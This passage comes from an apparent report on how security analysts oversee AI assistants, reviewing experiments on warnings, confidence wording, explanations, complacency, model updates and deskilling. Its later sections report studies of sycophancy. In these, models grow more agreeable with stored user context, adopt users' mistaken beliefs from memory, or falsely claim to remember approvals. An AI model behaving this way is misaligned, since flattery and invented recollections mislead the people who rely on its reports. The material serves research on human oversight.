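Team reliability, the share of answers the pair gets right, is 1 − E. The table covers 1,000 answers from an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time. At first the analyst catches 60% of the errors and overrides 2% of the right answers. A standing warning that the assistant can be wrong raises these figures to 80% and 6%.

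| Per 1,000 answers | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the analyst misses | 40 | 20 |
| Right answers the analyst overrides | 18 | 54 |
| Team errors | 58 (5.8%) | 74 (7.4%) |

The warning halves the number of errors analysts miss, but it still makes the team worse because analysts also override more right answers, which outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Overriding one extra percent of the right answers therefore cancels the benefit of catching an extra nine percent of the wrong ones. The same warning would help if the assistant were wrong more than one time in six. A warning that suits a weak assistant may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if analysts respond to it as before.

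The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but a SOC would not. In the laptop example, a missed infection meant 240 minutes of lost time and a needless isolation meant 60. If all the missed errors in the table were missed infections and all the wrong overrides were needless isolations, the warning would cut the time lost from 10,680 minutes to 8,040, even though it would increase the number of mistakes. A SOC should count the two kinds of mistake separately before deciding whether a change in wording has helped.

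Catch rates can also be far below 60%. The testers who stopped 13.6% of Anthropic's planted commands had an m of 86.4%.

### Stated confidence

A warning is most useful if it appears on wrong answers and not on right ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well models and their readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability that readers could not see.

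They scored both with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| Model | Questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

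All three models are old, but the gap is large and similar for each. The models' internal numbers contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations gave readers very little of it.

In a second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The more certain the wording, the more confident they were in the answer. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Among these, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates an assistant that words its confidence accurately, but nobody in the experiment used one.

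Better judgement did not lead to better answers. On the four-option multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could sense that an answer was doubtful but did not know which other one to choose. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so sensing that an answer is wrong should help more in triage than it did here.

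A model's internal confidence can be accurate on average without showing which answers are wrong. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time could report 75% confidence on every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

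For 1,000 yes-or-no answers, that means flagging more than 375 right ones along with most of the 250 wrong ones. An analyst who reversed every flagged answer would be wrong more than 37% of the time, compared with 25% for one who accepted them all. Low stated confidence is therefore a reason to check an answer rather than reverse it.

The choice of phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases.

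| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" scored below "I believe", which few designers would have guessed. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the order of the middle three phrases could be due to chance, but the difference between the highest and lowest scores is too large for that.

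### Doubt in the first person

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how such phrases affect people's decisions. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most could not answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

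One group saw plain answers. For the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other two and do not appear in the paper. The calculation is possible because the AI was wrong exactly half the time, but the results are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, not raw counts.

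| What participants saw | Correct | Agreed with the AI | Wrong answers caught | Right answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 63.9% | 80.9% | 33% | 5% |
| First-person doubt | 72.8% | 74.8% | 48% | 2% |
| Impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 77.6% | 40% | 5% |
| No AI | 74.2% | – | – | – |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly raised accuracy compared with plain answers, because people caught more errors. Impersonal doubt ("it's not clear") had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise language matters, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of doubt, so the case for first-person wording is weaker than it appears from the table.

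The researchers placed the warnings at random, so a warning did not indicate that an answer was wrong. The warnings seem to have made people more careful in general. Within the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on answers with a warning and 73.6% on answers without one, both well above the 63.9% of the group that saw no warnings. General caution does little harm when half the answers are wrong, because a one-point rise in the share of correct answers people reject then cancels only a one-point rise in the share of wrong answers they catch. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would need to be much better at telling wrong answers from right ones for the same caution to help.

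People who saw warnings phrased as first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again. They rated their intention to do so 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers. Some warnings never reach later readers. At the university SOC, analysts deleted the Companion's statements of doubt from 26 reports before filing them, so a colleague who opened one of those tickets later would see a firm verdict with no warning.

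### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations in their second experiment. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in those with long ones. But they were no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine words, and the researchers' analysis favours no real difference between the two. The researchers think readers were using length itself as a sign of quality.

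A longer message of this kind makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, which can improve the team's overall accuracy. If extra text moved the analyst in the first table from the cautious column back to the trusting one, team errors would fall from 7.4% to 5.8%, but missed errors would double. A SOC that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the longer messages worked, even though the analyst had become no better at telling which answers were wrong.

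The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little to compare the explanations with. An analyst who knows the logs might use the extra text better, depending on what it contained. The next experiments varied that content.

### Explanations

In many experiments, people accept wrong answers just as often when the AI explains itself as when it doesn't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this depends on effort, because people compare the work of checking an answer with the ease of accepting it. In one earlier experiment, the AI explained its answers to questions about a passage. Reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so it gave people no new reason to check the answer.

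They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first study, explanations didn't affect overreliance in easy mazes, but in hard ones, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Two more studies varied how hard the explanation was to follow, and easier explanations reduced overreliance more. In the fourth, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. The last study estimated how much money explanations were worth to people, who valued them most when the maze was hard or the explanation was simple.

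Mazes suit this theory well because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Few security alerts are as easy to check. An explanation that says a command "resembles known malware" gives the analyst no way to check the claim, however clearly it is written. The maze tasks still provide better evidence about errors than the network exercise by Hauptman and colleagues, which compared people's ratings of an agent that explained more and one that explained less.

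### Evidence the operator can check

Unlike explanations, links and log entries lead to something outside the assistant's own text, but they work only if somebody opens them. In the medical experiment, every AI answer came with links to its sources. Participants clicked a link on only about a third of the questions, yet on roughly two thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. One participant explained that it was enough for a link's title to match the AI's answer.

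The people without an AI had no links to skim, and they searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw plain answers. They were also more accurate (74.2% against 63.9%) and faster (an average of 1.6 minutes per question against 2.1). The AI's low accuracy explains part of this, but the result also shows that people can use a list of sources in place of their own search without getting the same benefit.

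The same risk applies to the Companion's screenshots, which analysts wanted before they would file its reports. A screenshot lets an analyst check a lookup quickly, but it can reassure an analyst who never looks closely. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* did not measure how long analysts spent on the screenshots or whether the screenshots helped them find errors.

### Who answers first

An analyst who sees the assistant's verdict first may look only for reasons to agree, so one remedy is to delay the verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they relied on an AI, such as delaying its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these measures made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

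A SOC might therefore introduce a delay that works and then find that its analysts want it removed. Whether it should keep the delay depends on how often the assistant is wrong. A delay might raise the share of the assistant's errors that analysts catch by ten percentage points, and the share of its correct answers that they wrongly override by five. If the assistant is wrong half the time, this delay is worthwhile, because it adds 5 points to the team's correct decisions and takes away 2.5. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the same delay adds 1 point and takes away 4.5.

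Asking the analyst to decide first prevents the assistant's verdict from influencing the analyst's, but the analyst's verdict may then influence the assistant's. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in pilot tests for *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, their study of phishing and intrusions, that overly agreeable models biased people's decisions. They instructed the assistants in the main study to reason independently, but some participants still put their own verdict in the question, as in "I see it as a 'phishing' email". An assistant that simply repeats that verdict does not provide a second opinion.

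An analyst can avoid both problems by first writing down a verdict, keeping it out of the chat, and asking a neutral question such as "Is this email phishing or legitimate?" The analyst and the assistant then both investigate the alert, which loses most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. This approach makes more sense for servers and other high-stakes cases, or for a random sample of alerts, than for the whole queue.

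### Phishing emails and intrusions

The main study by Tariq and colleagues had two parts. In one, 34 people judged six emails, three alone and three with an assistant based on Llama 2, a small model Meta released in 2023. In the other, 24 people with a background in computer science judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and two with GPT-4. None were professional analysts.

In the table, precision is the share of items flagged as attacks that were attacks, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of attacks that were flagged, so missed attacks lower it.

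| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Model alone | 60% | 100% |
| Phishing | Person alone | 73% | 91% |
| Phishing | Both | 77% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Model alone | 100% | 50% |
| Intrusion | Person alone | 73% | 59% |
| Intrusion | Both | 78% | 75% |

People did better with the assistant on every measure. The phishing model raised false alarms but missed no phishing, while the intrusion model missed half the attacks but raised no false alarms. Adding a person reduced each model's main type of error but introduced some of the other type. In both tasks, the pairs had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than either the person or the model alone.

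The gains came from participants correcting wrong answers after good advice more often than they abandoned right answers after bad advice. In the phishing task, they did the first 14 times and the second 3 times. In the intrusion task, the figures were 14 and 5. Participants also kept a wrong answer despite good advice 8 times with phishing and 6 times with intrusions. More persuasive wording could have corrected some of those 14 wrong answers, but it might also have added to the 8 right answers that participants abandoned after bad advice across the two tasks.

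About half of the phishing assistant's replies were definite, such as "This is a phishing email". The odds that a participant followed the advice were about 4.8 times as high when the reply was definite. Tariq and colleagues warn that confident wording can therefore amplify errors. That is likely, but the researchers did not assign the wording, so the assistant may have sounded definite mostly about obvious cases, where people would have agreed with it anyway.

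The scores also depend on very few items. The figures for the models alone are consistent with a single run through the six emails and four traffic samples, and detecting one more intrusion would have raised the second model's recall from 50% to 100%. Everyone did the intrusion task first alone and then with GPT-4, so practice could account for some of the gain on that task. The phishing task varied the order, and people did better with the assistant in both orders.

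### Incident summaries

Much of what an assistant writes in a SOC is open-ended text, such as incident summaries. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer et al., 2025) studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, summaries written entirely by a model often omitted critical details or introduced inaccuracies. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

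Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave nothing in the text for the reader to doubt. If a summary of the payroll alert leaves out that the block on the outside address ends at 09:00, the analyst who set the block may notice, but a manager who reads only the summary cannot. Someone who knows the incident therefore has to check the summary before it goes to people who don't. Making the summary easier to read does not help and may hurt, since it gives readers less reason to open the ticket.

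### Does the pair beat the better partner?

Tariq and colleagues' pairs did better than either partner working alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older kinds of software, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

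Both analyses express differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive figure means the pair did better.

| The pair compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the human and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The assistants helped people, but on average the stronger partner, whether person or AI, would have done better alone. The second row for 2026 uses only the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Without the outliers, the effect in that row shrinks to −0.20 but remains negative. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI.

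The average combines very different results for different tasks. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose among fixed options (−0.27) and better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. The partners' relative skill mattered even more. Pairs outperformed both partners working alone when the human was stronger (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

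Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors with the birds to reach 90% accuracy. With the reviews, they must have overridden at least 5.5% of its right answers to fall to 69%, and more if they caught any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

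Triage is a choice among fixed options, so as models improve, more of it will fall into the losing category. But an assistant can be better than the operator at reading an encoded command and worse at knowing whether the backup moved last week, which favours dividing the work over having both judge the whole alert. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better in both comparisons. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain (+0.22) was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues call the newer result exploratory because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

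The two analyses reached different results on explanations. In the first, neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference. In the second, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself. That gain cannot show that explanations help people find errors. If the AI is better at the task than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, and longer text might have that effect.

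### Does more transparency make a team more reliable?

The usual argument for transparency is that an analyst who knows more about how the assistant reached its answer will catch more of its mistakes. It needs four premises:

1. The extra text contains something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.
2. Using that text takes the analyst less effort than checking the answer directly.
3. The analyst therefore reads it and catches more errors.
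4. The benefit of catching those errors exceeds the cost of any extra right answers the analyst overrides.

Each can fail separately. The long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested failed the first, because they raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The medical links failed the third whenever people judged them by their titles. The warning in the first table fails the fourth if all mistakes are equally harmful.

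The second premise fails when reading takes longer than checking, and the conclusion can then be false even if the text is perfectly accurate. Suppose an analyst has 40 minutes for 120 alerts about scheduled jobs, and the assistant has judged 12 of them wrongly. Looking up a job in the schedule takes 20 seconds and shows whether the verdict is right. The assistant also gives 300 words of reasoning for each verdict, which take 75 seconds to read and would always reveal a mistake.

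| What the analyst does | Alerts covered in 40 minutes | Expected errors left | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up each job | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| Reads the reasoning | 32 | 8.8 | 7.3% |
| Trusts the verdict because the reasoning looks thorough | 120 | 12 | 10% |

The extra text can only do harm here. Analysts lose nothing by ignoring it, but those who read it run out of time, and those who take its length as a sign of care miss every error. A link to the relevant line of the schedule would help more than the 300 words.

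*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. It adds that answers to most tasks are hard to verify, whatever the explanation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* applies the same standard to security work, where automation is pointless if verifying a ticket takes more effort than solving it by hand.

Checking an assistant's verdict is sometimes much faster than reading all the material it examined. If the assistant reports that line 830 of a 2,000-line script sends the password file to an outside address, the analyst can confirm that in half a minute, whereas reading the whole script might take an hour. But if the assistant reports that the script is harmless, no single line can prove it. Alarms are therefore the easiest verdicts to check, while missed attacks come from wrong "harmless" verdicts, which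 are the hardest to check. When the assistant reports that a script is harmless, the most useful addition is a statement of what it did not examine, such as "I could not open the file that this script downloads", because that gives the analyst a specific place to look.

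## When mutual adjustment makes the team less reliable

An analyst who rarely finds a mistake in the assistant's "harmless" verdicts has good reason to check fewer of them, and it is just as reasonable for developers who see users approve agreeable answers to train the assistant to give more of them. Reasonable behaviour of this kind left the pair in the MSU example stuck at a poor equilibrium, and it can also make a pair that works well less reliable.

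### Checking less as the assistant improves

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls one version of this problem the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over. The team error formula shows how this can make the team less reliable even though the assistant has improved.

| | Assistant's error rate | Errors caught | Right answers overridden | Team's error rate |
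|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10% | 60% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Analysts catch fewer errors | 5% | 10% | 2% | 6.4% |
| Analysts also override less | 5% | 10% | 0.2% | 4.7% |

In the second row, analysts miss 45 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 40, even though the assistant makes half as many errors. For this to happen, the catch rate has to fall from 60% to below 22%. Analysts who check less will probably also override fewer right answers, and in that case, shown in the third row, the team improves. Even analysts who accepted every answer would be wrong only 5% of the time.

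That is a good reply if all mistakes are equally bad, but the third row still has 45 missed errors. If each missed error wastes 240 minutes and each wrong override wastes 60, as in the laptop example, the loss per 1,000 answers rises slightly, from 10,680 minutes to 10,914.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a related "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while the system works but worsens it when the system fails. The term comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in which the degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with performance in normal use and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, when people had to take over.

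The pattern was stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. The individual results imply that the −0.90 comes from just two experiments. The meta-analysis also concerns how much the automation did, not how accurate it was. Complete breakdowns are also easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer from a language model.

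In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such answers. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked about changes.

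Participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They relied on the AI too little in the first block, where they would have done better to accept every answer. In the last block they relied on it too much, accepting 42% of its answers when all of them were wrong. Their average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports a similar mismatch, in which trust depended on how reliable the automation was at first and did not follow later changes.

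Excessive checking may be more common than complacency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but still less than its reliability warranted.

Checking less can also be the right decision. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers, which are easier to control than people. A Claude model reviewed another AI's drafts, with instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Covering every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile when the stated error rate exceeded 4.5%. In 96% of reviews, the model made either all nine lookups or none, and it switched from none to all nine somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%.

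Suppose a reviewer checks every draft when the error rate is 5% but stops checking when it falls to 4%. Since a full check caught every error in the test, this improvement in the drafts would raise the number of missed errors from 0 to 40 per 1,000 drafts. Yet the average loss per draft, by the team's own valuation, would fall from 27 minutes to 24, so the team would be better off despite being less reliable. People may not switch so sharply, but telling analysts to be careful will have little effect if their workload gives them an incentive to skip checks.

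### Updates that break old habits

Experienced operators can save time by checking only the kinds of answer their assistant tends to get wrong, but an update can change which kinds those are. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. A new version raises the AI's overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its mistakes are now on elderly patients, where the doctor no longer looks for them.

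They measure an update's compatibility as

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors, and a score of 0 means it fails on everything the old version got right.

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which participants and an AI sorted 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, participants could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. They could learn from the results when to distrust the AI, for instance whenever an object was both blue and square.

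After 75 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than teams with no update, because participants had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

The game's payoffs show how large the effect could be. Suppose a participant knows exactly which 20 in every 100 objects the old version gets wrong. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall on the 80 objects the old version got right. The new version then gets only 65 of those 80 right, for a compatibility score of 0.81.

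| Version | Earnings per 100 objects with old habits | After learning the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | $3.20 | – |
| Update with no new errors | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Update whose errors are all new | $0.20 | $3.40 |

A participant who keeps the old habits accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones from the newest version and loses almost all the profit. Someone who had never played and accepted everything would earn $1.00. After relearning, the participant earns only 20 cents more per 100 objects than with the old version, so it takes another 1,500 objects to recover the loss from every 100 handled with old habits.

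The damage is temporary if people relearn quickly. Performance in the experiment stabilised again, but participants saw the result after every object. An analyst in a SOC who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict may never find out, so old habits could last much longer there.

Developers can also train the new version to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues minimise

L_c = L + λD

where L is the usual penalty for wrong answers, D is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much those cases matter. They simulated updates to models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Without the extra penalty, one model of hospital deaths became more accurate but had a compatibility score of only 0.40. With it, developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, though high compatibility cost more. *Personalization in Human-AI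 Teams* (2020) weighted the penalty towards each user's own history, which improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average but helped some users far more than others.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people who use a language model before and after an update, even though vendors released many updates in 2025 and 2026. The image-generation study by Jahani and colleagues is somewhat encouraging because prompts written for DALL-E 2 produced closer matches on DALL-E 3. But new failures can occur even when the average result improves, and no participant used both models.

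### An assistant that learns to agree

An assistant can also change between updates as it stores more information about its user. One risk is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Users may encourage sycophantic answers because they tend to like them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes work by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which such answers increased people's trust in the AI and their dependence on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that exchanges people find satisfying can weaken the scepticism they need for oversight.

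Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how ordinary chatbot use affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or a short profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on personal conflicts. They counted an answer as agreeable if it did not say the person seeking advice had done anything wrong.

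With a user profile, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so conversation length alone may explain part of the effect. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either the conversations or the profiles, which suggests that long use doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

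A stored mistake can have a larger effect. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a question that the belief would lead them to answer wrongly. Models received either the whole conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had saved from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

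| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories saved by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories saved by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories saved by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Memory systems save short extracts, and Bensal and colleagues found that these often kept the user's belief but left out the correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. If an analyst silently moves on after being corrected, the mistake stays in memory, so telling the assistant "I was wrong about that" may prevent a later error.

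Including the assistant's replies when extracting memories also reduced sycophancy in tests, as did saving a summary of the conversation. Neither change made the memory system worse at recalling facts.

The memories had just as strong an effect when the user was right. They corrected 72–87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions and 38–43% of those on science and medicine. A SOC needs this effect because a model's training doesn't cover facts such as when the payroll backup runs. But that training also provides no way to check an analyst's claim about the backup. A stored mistake might therefore affect answers to such questions more than it affected answers about science, where the model's training included knowledge that could contradict the user's belief.

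*OP-Bench* (2026) identifies another danger, in which a model agrees that the user told it something that isn't in its memory. For instance, an assistant might claim to remember that someone had approved a contractor's test.

Training an AI on people's judgements can spread their mistakes even when nobody is seeking approval. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

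New participants then made the same judgement, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's gradually shifted, from "sad" 50% of the time before they started working with the classifier to 61% in the last block. When people saw other people's answers instead, their judgements did not shift significantly.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias, its own bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. If a classifier finds little other pattern in the data, its best guess is the slightly more common label. A SOC that trained a model on hurried, inconsistent triage decisions could have the same problem.

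Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they traced the influence only from one group of people to the classifier and then to a second group. They did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so the experiment does not show how far the bias would grow. The influence can also be helpful. In a task with moving dots, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. People learned about as much from a biased algorithm as from an accurate one, but thought the biased one had influenced them less.

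### Losing independent knowledge

A second opinion is useful only if its errors can differ from those of the first. Suppose an analyst and an assistant each misjudge 10% of alerts. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of alerts, which gives them a reason to look again, and are both wrong on only 1%. If they come to make exactly the same errors, they never disagree and are both wrong on 10%, although neither has become less accurate.

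*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and shared errors among 576 medical novices who learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first experiment, the novices had an AI's help during training, during the diagnoses that followed, during both, or not at all. Those who trained with the AI became more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But their errors were more alike than those of people who had help only during the later diagnoses.

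In the second experiment, novices who used the AI for an earlier set of diagnoses did better on a later set without it, and their errors became less alike. AI advice therefore does not always make people think the same way, and its timing seems to matter. Both experiments involved beginners, who could learn a lot from good examples and had little expertise to lose, so they do not show how AI advice affects experienced analysts.

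Other experiments found that people learned less with AI. In one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, students who had received complete solutions to mathematics problems from an AI did worse once they lost access to it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs, particularly if they had delegated the work. Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline on reasoning tasks, mostly among people who had asked for the answer directly.

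The kind of help the AI gave probably explains much of the difference. The cancer AI left novices to examine the scan themselves, while a complete solution lets a student skip the problem. Similarly, a new analyst may learn triage from an assistant that shows which log entries matter, but has little to learn from one that only writes "harmless".

Skilled people can also defer to an AI that is wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* cites research in radiology and pathology in which wrong AI suggestions led doctors to reverse correct diagnoses. These doctors still had the skill, since they had just made those diagnoses themselves. They may lose it if they defer so often that they stop forming their own view.

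The amount of control an AI teammate has can also affect learning. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* found that people's performance could stop improving when an AI gained influence over the team's shared resources, while reducing the AI's influence could encourage them to improve. People did not consistently object to the AI's growing influence, and they accepted it if the AI used the resources to help them reach their own goals. A manager therefore could not have told from their satisfaction that they had stopped learning.

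Believing that a teammate is an AI may itself affect how a team performs. In the control task described earlier, *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* found that all-human teams gained more from experience than teams with an "AI" that a human expert was secretly playing. The all-human teams also performed better overall, but not on easy tasks. A lack of skill in the "AI" cannot explain the gap, so people must have worked differently with a partner they took for a machine.

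### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Regular practice without the assistant is the remedy that has been studied the longest. The National Academies cite experiments with earlier kinds of automation in which periods of manual work kept operators more engaged and helped them retain their skills. Designers can schedule these periods or trigger them when an operator's performance drops. Analysts in a SOC, for example, could investigate one alert in twenty by hand. The experiments do not show whether such practice would be enough with a language model, which takes over more of the reasoning than an autopilot does.

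Asking people to give their own answer first is a milder form of practice, but it did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound experiment from the AI's mistakes. Half of them classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy held steady as the AI deteriorated, but they often dropped correct answers after seeing the AI's. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for the doctors who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first might still preserve skill over a longer period, but they did not test this.

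One recommendation is that hospitals and developers share responsibility for noticing changes, because they can track results across many patients. This responsibility should also be shared when an assistant is updated. A notice that accuracy has risen from 90% to 95% doesn't show analysts where the new mistakes are. Before switching, a security operations centre could run both versions on a few hundred past alerts whose outcomes it knows, then show analysts the ones that only the old version got right. Nobody seems to have tested whether showing analysts these alerts changes what they check.

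Planted errors are useful for measuring how well people check an AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a SOC that plants obvious mistakes could overestimate how well its staff check. Noticing an error also did not always lead to a revision. The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one.

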